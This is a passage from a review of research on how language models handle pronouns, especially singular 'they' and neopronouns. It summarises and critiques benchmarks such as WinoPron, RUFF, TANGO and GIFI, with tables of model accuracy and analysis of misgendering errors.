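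| Training | *hij* | *zij* ("she") | *hen* | *die* | Unseen neopronouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Tags, from scratch | 76.5% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Tags, continued | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% | 49.6% |
| Swapped, from scratch | 86.9% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 51.7% |
| Swapped, continued | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 53.4% |

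Swapping closed the gap without hurting performance on *hij* and *zij*. Continued training lowered F1 on the unaltered test documents only from 55.6% to 55.2%. Training on tags failed, probably because the system then had to handle real words and had not learned from the tags that *die* could be a pronoun for one person.

Just seven swapped documents, three or four per pronoun, were enough to raise the score for *die* from 65.8% to 78.4%, in a run that started somewhat above the average.

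The best system resolved barely half of the neopronouns it had not been trained on, although the paper's summary states that the benefit extends to unseen neopronouns. Training on three documents for each neopronoun raised the average from 49.7% to 67.3%, and training on 15 raised it to 84.5%. A developer could therefore add a new pronoun with little data, but would have to train the system again for each one. The test documents are ordinary text with the pronouns changed, so the scores may not hold for text that people wrote about nonbinary people.

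The Dutch results suggest that splitting is not the main cause of the difficulty. The tokenizer keeps *hij*, *zij*, *hen* and *die* whole, so splitting cannot explain the 31-point gap. Among the neopronouns, *zhij* is split into three pieces and scored 84.6% before any extra training, while *zem* is kept whole and scored 35.7%. *Zhij* looks like a blend of *hij* and *zij*, whereas *zem* resembles no existing pronoun. Splitting may even help if the pieces link the word to a familiar pronoun. But this comparison involves only six words and a different kind of tokenizer from Pythia's.

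### Switching off neurons

A more recent approach intervenes while the model writes, without changing the training text. You et al. ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and recorded how strongly each model's neurons, the small units inside each layer, responded. They classed a neuron as neutral if it responded clearly more to neutral sentences than to the others. Many of the gender-related neurons were in the first few layers.

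The researchers then asked the model to rewrite sentences in neutral wording while they switched off its masculine and feminine neurons. If the method works, the share of neutral words should rise or hold steady, and the shares of masculine and feminine words should fall. Compared with the same prompt without the intervention, the neutral share rose by 0.22 percentage points in one of the four combinations of model and test set, or about one extra neutral word in every 23 sentences of 20 words. The share barely changed in two others and fell by 0.31 points in the fourth.

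Two people rated 200 outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and their results were more positive. One judged that the text had the requested gender in 99.0% of cases, up from 85.4% without the intervention, and the other in 94.4%, up from 86.9%. One rater found that the intervention made the text keep its meaning less often, in 85.9% of cases instead of 93.4%, while the other saw a slight improvement. These ratings pool masculine, feminine and neutral targets, so the gain in gender accuracy may have come mainly from the masculine and feminine ones.

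The method made results for *he* and *she* only slightly worse, but its intended effect was also tiny. The list of neutral words includes *they*, *person* and *manager* but no neopronouns, so the study provides no evidence on whether the method would make a model more likely to write *xe*.

### What preference training changes

Chatbot developers usually train a model further after it has learned from raw text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour answers that people liked over ones they rejected. Tang and colleagues point out that the models in the 2023 pronoun test had undergone neither, so this training is a plausible explanation for the later improvement.

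In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) compared how four models wrote about trans and nonbinary people at four stages: the original model, after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training, and after both. Each model continued prompts such as *Alex is genderfluid and*, and a classifier judged whether the result showed negative regard for the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the classifier found negative regard for trans and nonbinary identities than for people described simply as women or men.

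| Model | Original | Examples only | Preferences only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The full sequence, which is closest to how developers make chatbots, widened the gap in three of the four models. Preference training alone narrowed it in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. After training, models that had written neutrally about a person often wrote about rejection, hardship or sex instead.

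A second test used pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they named. In seven of the eight models with preference training, that training favoured the version about trans or nonbinary people in clearly more than half of the pairs. The share reached 91.5% for Llama 13B after both stages.

The training data may be partly responsible. One of the three preference collections came from Reddit and included arguments about transgender athletes, but Ovalle and colleagues did not separate its effect from biases the models already had. All four models are small and date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The results also don't measure pronoun use. A model could learn to use *xe* when instructed and still write something demeaning about the person.

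### Which explanation fits the newer models?

Any explanation of the earlier failures has to allow for the near-perfect scores of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on stated neopronouns in 2025.

Splitting was a handicap for the small Pythia models, as the parity experiment shows, but several results suggest that it was not the main obstacle. *Thon*, which Pythia's tokenizer splits in every form, had the highest accuracy of any neopronoun in the 2023 test. Models did worst on neopronouns in subject gaps, even though subject forms such as *xe*, *ey* and *ze* are the most likely to stay whole. These comparisons are imperfect because the models in that test used several tokenizers. In German, a short, familiar piece can evidently be harder for models than an unusual word split into fragments. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, found that models did far worse on the neopronoun *en* than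 on the more unusual *xier*. They tentatively blame a clash with common German word pieces, since *-en* is a frequent ending.

Splitting a pronoun into pieces can also distort tests based on probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces puts split pronouns at a disadvantage. Mewes and colleagues used the average over the pieces instead, but that can favour a long pronoun whose later pieces are easy to guess from the first.

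Pythia models did not get better at handling *xe* as they grew from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that GPT-2, Vicuna and Phi-3 often replaced a pronoun from the prompt or left it out, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so less. Vicuna and Phi-3 also had instruction training, so that alone was not enough. The effect of size is harder to isolate among these later models, because the ones that did better also differ in training data.

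The best evidence for instruction training is indirect. In 2023, worked examples helped LLaMA-7B a lot, though they did not change its size, its vocabulary or anything it had learned. Instruction training plausibly has the same effect without the examples.

The rarity of neopronouns still matters when the text gives a model no example to copy. Mewes and colleagues gave models German sentences with gender-neutral nouns and articles, which call for a neopronoun. The models almost never chose one unless it had appeared in an earlier sentence, in which case they could usually reproduce it. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* likewise found that accuracy remained much lower for neopronouns than for *he* and *she*, and varied more from run to run. When models replaced a neopronoun, they mostly wrote *he* or *she*, and less often *they*.

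The most likely explanation is that models gave neopronouns low probability because they were rare in training text, that splitting them into pieces made this worse in small models, and that larger models with instruction training learned to follow the prompt despite this. A cleaner test would run the same neopronoun items on one model before and after each stage of training, at several sizes. The 16 model versions in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* are public and would allow this at up to 13 billion parameters.

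## 2024 to 2026: keeping pronouns straight when two people are mentioned

In 2025, Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always used a person's stated neopronoun correctly in texts that gave pronouns for only one person. Several studies since 2024 have used texts about two people, but none of them tested those two models. In these studies, adding a single sentence about a second person often lowered scores sharply, though the size of the drop varied widely between models.

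### A corrected Winogender

*WinoPron* is a rebuilt version of Winogender, the 2018 coreference test about people and their occupations. Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 had a subject pronoun, 27 had a possessive and only 4 had an object pronoun such as *him*. About 17% of the templates needed a different verb form when the pronoun was *they*.

The new test has 120 templates for each of the three forms. Filling all 360 with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* gives 1,440 sentences. The templates come in pairs that are identical up to the pronoun. For example, when a counselor informs a patient that *xyr qualifications were in psychology*, *xyr* refers to the counselor, but it refers to the patient if the sentence ends with *xyr insurance* covering the sessions.

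The table shows F1 for seven of the nine systems. Random guessing would score about 50%. LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference systems from 2023. SpanBERT, shown in two sizes, is the model Baumler and Rudinger had tested on singular *they*. FLAN-T5 is a general language model that Google trained to follow instructions, shown in versions with 0.8, 2.9 and 11.3 billion parameters.

| System | *he* | *she* | *they* | *xe* | Subject | Object | Possessive |
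| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingMess | 79.2% | 76.3% | 67.5% | 8.5% | 73.5% | 52.2% | 67.4% |
| CAW-coref | 79.6% | 76.6% | 63.7% | 38.6% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| SpanBERT-base | 62.8% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 67.2% | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| SpanBERT-large | 71.5% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 59.5% | 73.6% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 70.3% | 85.1% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
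| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.8% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 94.7% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 90.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 96.7% | 79.1% | 90.7% |

LingMess hardly ever linked *xe* to anyone. Its precision on *xe* was 100%, but its recall was only 4.4%, and just 1.1% in simpler sentences that mention one person. It was therefore failing to treat *xe* as a pronoun, like the systems that Cao and Daumé tested on GICoref in 2020, rather than mixing people up. The two larger FLAN-T5 models did almost equally well on all four pronouns, perhaps because their instruction training included coreference tasks.

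Every system did worst on object pronouns. The researchers suggest that frequency is part of the reason, since *him* appears about half as often as *he* or *his* in large training collections. But the test sentences also differ between pronoun forms, and some of the object sentences are clumsy, such as one about *sessions for him to be able to closely monitor progress*. Choosing between two people cannot be the whole problem, because SpanBERT-large scored 67.5% on object pronouns even when the sentence mentioned only one person, compared with 99.3% on subject pronouns.

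All the systems scored lower than they did on the original Winogender, but for different reasons. LingMess fell from 85.5% to 64.4%, and about half of that drop comes from adding *xe*. FLAN-T5-xxl fell from 97.5% to 88.8%, almost entirely because of object and possessive pronouns.

### Solving a sentence with every pronoun

An average can hide that a system works for some people and not for others. *WinoPron* therefore also reports pronoun consistency, the share of templates that a system gets right with all four pronouns. This score cannot exceed the system's accuracy on its worst pronoun. LingMess solved 78.6% of the templates with *he* but only 4.4% with *xe*, and its consistency was 4.2%, or 15 of 360 templates. Random guessing would give 6.25%.

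SpanBERT-large had the highest consistency, at 60.0%, and the researchers conclude that it handles different pronouns better than the more accurate FLAN-T5 models. This result is less impressive alongside a second measure, which counts a pair of templates as solved only if the system gets both endings right with the same pronoun. SpanBERT-large solved 41.2% of pairs. Given its overall accuracy of 69.7%, it must have got exactly one ending right in about 57% of pairs, which is what happens when a system picks the same person however the sentence ends. A program that always chose the counselor over the patient would have a pronoun consistency of 50% without understanding the sentences.

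The comparison with FLAN-T5 is also doubtful. FLAN-T5-xxl was between 86.6% and 89.7% accurate on each pronoun, so it must have solved at least 53% of the templates with all four pronouns, yet its reported consistency is 43.9%. The researchers gave it each sentence with 30 variations of the prompt, so the 43.9% probably also reflects answers that changed with the prompt's wording.

### Social reasoning with neopronouns

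Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested whether neopronouns make it harder for a model to answer questions about a situation. Their test, SlayQA, draws on Social IQa, an existing set of three-option multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They kept 1,388 items in which pronouns refer to at least two named people, then replaced *he* and *she* with randomly chosen neopronouns. In one item, Sydney catches *xyr son Austin* smoking pot after *xe told em not to*, and the question is what will happen to Sydney. The option that gives the whole text the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer.

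| Model | Original pronouns | Neopronouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| RedPajama 3B, base | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| RedPajama 3B, instruction-trained | 41.4% | 40.8% |
| RedPajama 3B, chat | 44.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 46.4% | 44.2% |

All five models scored slightly lower with neopronouns, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but with 1,388 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Counting the questions on which a model's answer changed would be a better check, but the paper does not report that number. The five results are also not independent, because every model answered the same questions.

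The bigger problem is that the models were not good at the task to begin with. Guessing gives 33.3%, so if a model mostly cannot answer the questions, its score cannot fall much when the pronouns change. Bunzeck and Zarrieß themselves doubt the quality of Social IQa, in which they found many "correct" answers confusing or close to nonsense. The expected answer about Sydney, for example, is *angry xyr kid did this*, which doesn't fit the question. Models may also be able to answer many items without working out the pronouns, as Brandl and colleagues suggested about inference. The small drops are therefore weak evidence either way about whether models understand neopronouns.

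### The bartender and the customer

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, tested whether a model can go on using the right pronoun for one person after the text has mentioned another. Their test is called RUFF, and an item has up to three parts:

1. An introduction shows which pronoun a person uses: *The bartender thought the day was going badly for xem.*
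2. Between zero and five distractors describe someone with a different pronoun: *The customer was happy because the new shoes fit her well.*
3. A final sentence about the first person has a gap: *The bartender made a strong drink for ___ to get a bigger tip.*

The answer is *xem*. Only the first distractor names the customer, and any others use just a pronoun, as in *Her sleep had been fitful*.

RUFF covers 60 occupations and the pronouns *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*, in the same three forms as *WinoPron*. The combinations give more than 5.6 million items, from which the researchers drew three samples of 2,160 for each number of distractors. They tested 37 versions of models from nine families, with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. For most models, the test compared the probabilities of the four pronouns, so random guessing would score 25%.

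People find this easy. One of the researchers and a second annotator each filled in 600 gaps and made one mistake (99.8% accuracy).

Without distractors, every model beat guessing, and the best, MosaicBERT, reached 95%. Accuracy was highest for *he*, then *she*, and clearly lower for *they* and *xe*. BERT-large got 78% right on *xe* and 60% on *they*. Among models that read only from left to right, as chatbots do, all the OPT and Pythia versions below 2.7 billion parameters scored worse than guessing on *xe*. Left-to-right models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more did better on *xe* than on *they*, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 96% right on *xe*.

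That contrasts sharply with the 2023 results, in which OPT-6.7B chose stated neopronouns only 11.9% of the time. RUFF is easier in some ways. It offers four candidates instead of eleven, and the introduction always contains the exact form that belongs in the gap, so a model never has to work out *xyr* from *xe*. It also uses the pronoun in an ordinary sentence instead of stating which pronouns the person uses, which may be closer to what these models saw in training.

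One distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. More distractors made the left-to-right models steadily worse, and the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, fell to 37% with five. BERT-style models, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT still scored 87% with five, although it has only 137 million parameters. Gautam and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions helps a model connect the two mentions of the bartender, but they did not test this. Nearly all chatbots are built on left-to-right models, so they would lack this advantage.

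### Copying the nearest pronoun or falling back on a stereotype

A model that gets the bartender's pronoun wrong could be repeating the customer's pronoun or using the one it associates with bartenders. To tell these errors apart, Gautam and colleagues first gave each model the final sentence alone and recorded which pronoun it produced. Suppose a model produces *him* for the bartender in this test, and the customer's pronoun in the full example is *her*. In the full example, *her* is then a copying error, *him* is a bias error and *them* is neither. The researchers left out cases where the customer's pronoun matched the one the model had produced in the first test, because copying and bias would lead to the same mistake.

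Copying and bias together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In the left-to-right models, the share due to copying rose as distractors were added, then levelled off just below 85%. In the BERT-style models, that share fell, and the models increasingly used their default pronoun instead. Larger models generally copied more and used their defaults less.

This also makes the good results without distractors weaker evidence that models keep track of who is who. A model that repeats the latest pronoun would score 100% on those items and zero as soon as the text mentions a customer. High scores with distractors can also mislead, because the first pronoun in a RUFF item is always the right one. A program that copied it would get everything right without keeping track of anyone. Changing the order of the sentences would remove this shortcut.

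Asking a model to think step by step did not help. FLAN-T5-xxl did worse this way, and its written reasoning was often just an answer, which did not always match its final answer.

### Newer models differ widely

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, all instruction-tuned, on RUFF items. The options were *he*, *she* and *they*, with *xe* left out, so guessing gives 33%. The table shows overall accuracy with no distractor and with one, then accuracy for each pronoun with one distractor.

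| Model | No distractor | One distractor | *he* | *she* | *they* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.4% | 51.6% | 41.7% | 45.8% | 67.7% |
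| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |

The average drop is about 20 points, ranging from 8 points for OLMo 2 13B to 42 for Llama 3.1 70B. Model size is a poor predictor of performance with a distractor. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the larger Gemma and far better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

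A small drop is not always a good sign either. Qwen2.5 7B lost only 9 points, but its score had little room to fall because it seems to have answered *he* most of the time, whatever the text said. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have favored *they* instead, scoring 97.0% on *they* but no better than guessing on *he* and *she*. Someone who goes by *they* would find it very reliable, although it probably wasn't tracking which pronoun each person used.

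Trinley and colleagues also looked inside the models. They copied parts of a model's internal activity from one text into its processing of another, then checked whether the answer changed as expected. They found traces of three influences in each of the six models they examined most closely: the pronoun the text gives the person, the most recent pronoun and the stereotype for the occupation. A formula combining the three closely matched the probabilities that all ten models gave to each pronoun, scoring between 0.915 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Leaving the person's own pronoun out of the formula changed the score by less than 0.01 in eight of the ten models, and the researchers conclude that this influence contributes little.

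That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the best scores in the table. The distractor's pronoun is always wrong, and a stereotype matches the right answer only about a third of the time, so a model that relied only on those two cues could not reach 82%. The formula describes runs that the researchers altered by copying activity between texts, and ordinary runs may differ. The measure is also lenient, because a formula with only the person's own pronoun still scored between 0.70 and 0.98.

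### Training in step-by-step reasoning

Since 2024, many developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, mainly on mathematics, code and logic. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, asked whether this carries over to pronouns. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 sample answers, three quarters of them worked solutions to such formal problems. Gautam compared each model with its original on six tests:

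- GAP, *WinoPron* and a third coreference test called KnowRef-60K, in which the model says whom a pronoun refers to;
- *MISGENDERED*, RUFF without distractors and RUFF with one, in which the model supplies the pronoun.

The models' average accuracy rose on all six tests, by 31% in relative terms (for example, from 40% to about 52%). But on the tests where Gautam could calculate chance accuracy, such as KnowRef-60K and RUFF with one distractor, most of the retrained models did only slightly better than choosing blindly between the right answer and the distractor. Accuracy was also about 20 points lower when models had to supply a pronoun than when they had to interpret one.

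DeepSeek's training also taught the models to answer questions, which accounts for part of the gain but has little to do with pronouns. Five of the six original models had no instruction training, so they often gave no usable answer. One of these, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, improved by 68% in relative terms. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, the only original that already followed instructions, gained less on the coreference tests and got worse on *MISGENDERED* and on RUFF without distractors.

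Gautam tried to separate the two effects by testing other versions of the Qwen models. DeepSeek's training helped much more than ordinary instruction training on the coreference tests, so it probably improved the reasoning itself. Ordinary instruction training helped more on the tests that require supplying a pronoun. This fits the evidence from one-person tests that much of the improvement on neopronouns came from models learning to follow the prompt.

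The written reasoning gives some idea of how models deal with unfamiliar pronouns. In one case, a model had to fill in a pronoun for Elijah, whose pronouns were *ae/aer/aer*. It compared the set with *he* and *him*, worked out that the sentence needed an object form, and correctly chose *aer*. Another text gave Keith's pronouns as *co/co/cos/coself*. The model took *co* to mean a couple of people, reasoned that Keith might want to be with close friends, and picked *co*, which happened to be right. Gautam read the reasoning for 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and found it plausible in 78% of them, though plausible reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

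### How much the one-person scores can tell

Qwen2.5 72B was tested on both the 2025 one-person test and RUFF, so it gives the most direct comparison. On the one-person test, it got 86% to 94% right on *he*, *she* and *they* without examples. On RUFF, adding one sentence about a customer cut its overall accuracy from 93% to 82%. A model that scores well when one person is mentioned may therefore do worse with two, even if the model is fairly capable and the pronouns are common.

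The drop could be much smaller for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. These studies included neither model, partly because Gautam and colleagues avoided commercial services that might use the test items as training data. Kimi K3's high score on Hartmann's test of singular *they* suggests that the strongest models now use context far better than those of 2024. But recognising whom *they* refers to is easier than supplying *xem* for the bartender after a sentence about someone else, and the 2026 RUFF results leave out *xe*. Running the existing *xe* items on current models, with the order of the sentences varied, would be an easy way to check whether the drop is smaller.

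## 2023 to 2026: what models write when the text is free

A fill-in-the-blank test requires the model to produce a pronoun, but a model writing a biography or rewriting an email can repeat the person's name instead, or add a word such as *girl* that indicates a gender without a pronoun. Such text is closer to what people use chatbots for, but much harder to score.

### Continuing a sentence about Casey

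In *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) built a test of free writing called TANGO. They took sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a community site about nonbinary people and topics, and replaced the person in each with someone else. The model continues prompts such as *Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film*. The 2,880 prompts cover *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey* and *fae* equally. Three quarters of them give the person a name, which may be typical of men, typical of women or neither. The rest describe someone the speaker does not know well, such as *the cellist in my orchestra*. Linguists call this kind of phrase a distal antecedent. An antecedent is the word or phrase that a pronoun refers back to.

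The researchers counted misgendering by comparing the first pronoun in the continuation with the one in the prompt. If the prompt uses *they* for Casey and the first pronoun in the continuation is *he*, the continuation counts as misgendering, even if *he* refers to Casey's brother.

They had first tried to avoid this weakness with coreference tools from the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, which should be able to tell Casey from the brother. On 30 trial sentences, both tools linked *he*, *she* and *they* to the right person every time, but never linked a neopronoun to anyone. A count based on these tools would therefore have missed every correct use of *xe*. The Hugging Face tool also changed *ey* to *hey*.

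On 1,200 continuations, the first-pronoun rule matched the majority verdict of three crowdworkers 85% of the time for GPT-2, 89% for GPT-Neo and 95% for OPT. The crowdworkers' own error rate on neopronouns was 45% before a short lesson and 17% after it. The table shows how often the crowdworkers judged that a continuation kept the person's pronoun.

| Model | *he* and *she* | *they* | Neopronouns |
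| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | 81.8% | 46.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 83.9% | 36.5% | 16.6% |
| OPT (350 million) | 93.7% | 46.7% | 60.8% |

OPT's 60.8% is misleading because the model often repeated the prompt, including its pronoun. When the prompt used *xe*, the models mostly switched to *he*. They also treated *fae* as a noun, putting *the* or *a* before it in 43% of its uses as a subject. *Fae* is also an ordinary word for fairies, so this error may have more to do with that pronoun than with neopronouns in general.

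People accept singular *they* more readily for a distant acquaintance than for someone they call by name, and Ovalle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. In versions with about 350 million parameters, OPT kept *they* for 66.7% of distal antecedents but 22.2% of gender-neutral names. GPT-Neo kept it for 45.8% and 32.1%, while GPT-2 kept it at nearly the same rate for both. The pattern reversed in the smallest versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, so the evidence that models share it is weak.

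ChatGPT, then a few months old, kept *he* and *she* 96% of the time, *they* 95% and neopronouns 74%. It did far better than the other three models tested, and its remaining problem was almost entirely with neopronouns.

### Newer models on the same prompts

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* extended 200 of the TANGO prompts to eleven pronoun sets and tested 22 models on them, from GPT-2 to Claude 4 Sonnet. Average accuracy was 75% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-2.

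Eight of the eleven sets are neopronouns. If Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o were perfect on the other three, they got about 66% and 63% of the neopronouns right. In Tang and colleagues' gap-filling test, the same two models averaged about 98% and 97%. Both models are therefore much less likely to use a neopronoun such as *xem* in their own sentences than to put it in the right gap.

Part of that difference comes from continuations without any pronoun, which the researchers counted as failures even though they misgender nobody. For example, when a prompt said that an auditor would read a book *by emself*, GPT-4o continued that the auditor would give feedback independently. Gemini 1.5 Pro used no pronoun in almost half of its continuations, which explains much of its low score.

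When models replaced a neopronoun, they tended to change *ae*, *co* and *thon* to *he*, and *xe* and *ze* to *she*. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced neopronouns with *they* more than any other model did.

Claude 4 Sonnet also changed common pronouns to fit a name. When a prompt described Sophia as *best known for his book*, the model repeated the sentence with *her book*. This helps explain its score of 41.7% in Tang and colleagues' reverse task, where it had to infer gender from *he* and a woman's name. In free text, the same substitution misgenders a person whose pronoun the prompt has given.

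A separate set of prompts gave no gender, only a statement such as *My friend is a doctor*. No model wrote a neopronoun in reply. In prompts about occupations, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote *she* 72% of the time, *he* 26% and *they* 2%. It nearly always used a gendered pronoun, but usually *she* rather than the old default of *he*.

The index itself averages seven measures:

- how evenly the model handles the eleven pronoun sets;
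- whether changing the pronoun alters the mood, the toxicity or the meaning of the text (three measures);
- whether pronouns follow stereotypes about hobbies and character, or about occupations (two measures);
- whether the pronoun in a mathematics problem affects the model's accuracy.

Overall scores ran from 49 out of 100 for Vicuna to 73 for GPT-4o, but they are a poor guide to pronoun use. GPT-2 beat GPT-4o on both stereotype measures. The plain accuracies for each pronoun set are more informative than the combined score, which measures only how even a model's accuracy is across the sets. Its formula is 1 ÷ (1 + *s*/*m*), where *m* is the mean accuracy across the sets and *s* is the standard deviation. A model that was right 20% of the time on every set would score a perfect 1, while one that was right 100% of the time on *he*, *she* and *they* and 70% on each neopronoun would score only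 about 0.85, despite being more accurate on every set.

### The same items as gaps and as free text

The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet's two results could come from the prompts as well as the type of test. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by running the same items through both types of test. The items came from *MISGENDERED*, TANGO and RUFF (without distractors), and covered the pronouns *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral, all openly available.

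One *MISGENDERED* item reads *Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Reise was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion.* It became three tests:

- The probability-based version keeps the gap, as in the original test, but with four pronouns to choose from instead of eleven.
- In one generation-based version, the model gets only the text before the gap and continues from there.
- In the other, it gets the whole text with *Xe* in the gap and continues after it.

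TANGO took a model's own continuation, cut it to contain one pronoun, and compared the four alternative pronouns in that position. It used the rewriting algorithm that Sun and colleagues built in 2021 to keep the verbs correct.

The probability-based and generation-based results disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. In each disagreement, a model chose the right pronoun in one version and misgendered the person in the other.

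Although the two results agreed on four fifths of items, the correlation between them was close to zero for *MISGENDERED*. This can happen when a model passes most items, because the results then agree mainly on passes. For example, if a model fails 10 items out of 100 in each version, and only one of those items is the same, it passes 81 items in both versions and fails one in both, so the results agree on 82. But its chance of failing an item in one version is 10% whether or not it failed that item in the other.

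Subramonian and colleagues used Matthews's correlation coefficient, which allows for this. If *a* items pass both versions, *b* pass only the first, *c* pass only the second, and *d* fail both, the coefficient is (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)). In the example, *ad* is 81 × 1 and *bc* is 9 × 9, so the correlation is zero. For *MISGENDERED*, the values were between −0.05 and 0.18 when models began writing from before the gap. Mixtral 8x22B had no value for *xe* because it passed every item in the probability-based version, leaving no failures to compare.

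Correlations were much higher for TANGO, between 0.40 and 0.76. The researchers conclude that models would be unlikely to write the artificial sentences in *MISGENDERED* and RUFF, whereas the gaps made from TANGO are in text the model has just produced. However, some of that agreement is built in, because the probability-based version rescores a pronoun that the same model had just generated.

Disagreements can go in either direction, so the 20.2% does not show that gap-filling tests overrate models. Some of it is also chance. The researchers had each model continue every prompt five times, and the results varied, most of all for *xe* on *MISGENDERED*, so two runs of the same generation-based test would also disagree on some items. The correlations are stronger evidence, and they suggest that passing a *MISGENDERED* item barely predicts whether a model will misgender that person when it continues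 the text.

### What 2,400 outputs contained

For the generation-based scores, the researchers used TANGO's first-pronoun rule and counted outputs without a pronoun as correct. To check the rule, two of them read 2,400 outputs based on *MISGENDERED* and RUFF. They marked whether each output used the person's pronoun, misgendered the person or used no pronoun for them. They agreed on 96% of the 200 outputs that both had read.

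The rule missed texts that began with the right pronoun and switched later. It also wrongly flagged some texts, such as one about a dietitian who goes by *he*, because the first pronoun was *them*, which referred to things people forget.

Many outputs that the rule had counted as correct contained no pronoun. Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead, sometimes in strings of short sentences all beginning with the same name. OLMo 2 13B did this very often. Llama 3.1 70B did it particularly for *xe* when it wrote from before the gap, though it used the other pronouns correctly. Giving a model one correct use of the pronoun to start from made it more likely to use the pronoun again.

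The two readers also noted gendered words that the prompts did not call for. After a prompt giving Elizabeth's pronouns as *he/him/his*, OLMo 2 7B wrote that Elizabeth was a girl, and Mixtral 8x22B wrote *She's transgender*. Such words were much more common in texts based on *MISGENDERED*, which has names and stated pronouns, than in those based on RUFF, which has occupations. Counting pronouns does not detect these words. Whether they are misgendering depends on the person, since some people who go by *he* call themselves girls.

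Models sometimes used the correct pronouns but added unwelcome content. Mixtral 8x7B used *xe* for a character called Bralyn, then invented a school that taught there were only two genders. Models also tended to give everyone in a story the same pronoun, so a programmer who went by *xe* might have a boss who also did. This resembles the copying errors in RUFF, except that here the model invented the second person, so no pronoun for them is incorrect.

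All six seem to be base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Some of their outputs were barely text, including one that counted upwards from 2. Chatbots produce far less output like this, so the frequency of each problem may be different in chatbots.

### Rewriting a message about Mrs. Thompson

*ProText*, which Apple researchers published in March 2026, tests chatbots on a more ordinary task, rewriting text. A hundred English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 short texts, mostly messages and notes, averaging 66 words. Each text is about a person with a particular name, occupation, title or family role, and uses *he*, *she*, *they* or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text as journalism and to make it funnier. Another language model identified the pronouns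 in the rewrites, and people checked its labels.

If the original used *he* or *she*, both models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. If it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often introduced *he* or *she*, and the choice followed stereotypes. For people whose name or job suggested neither gender, *he* was more common.

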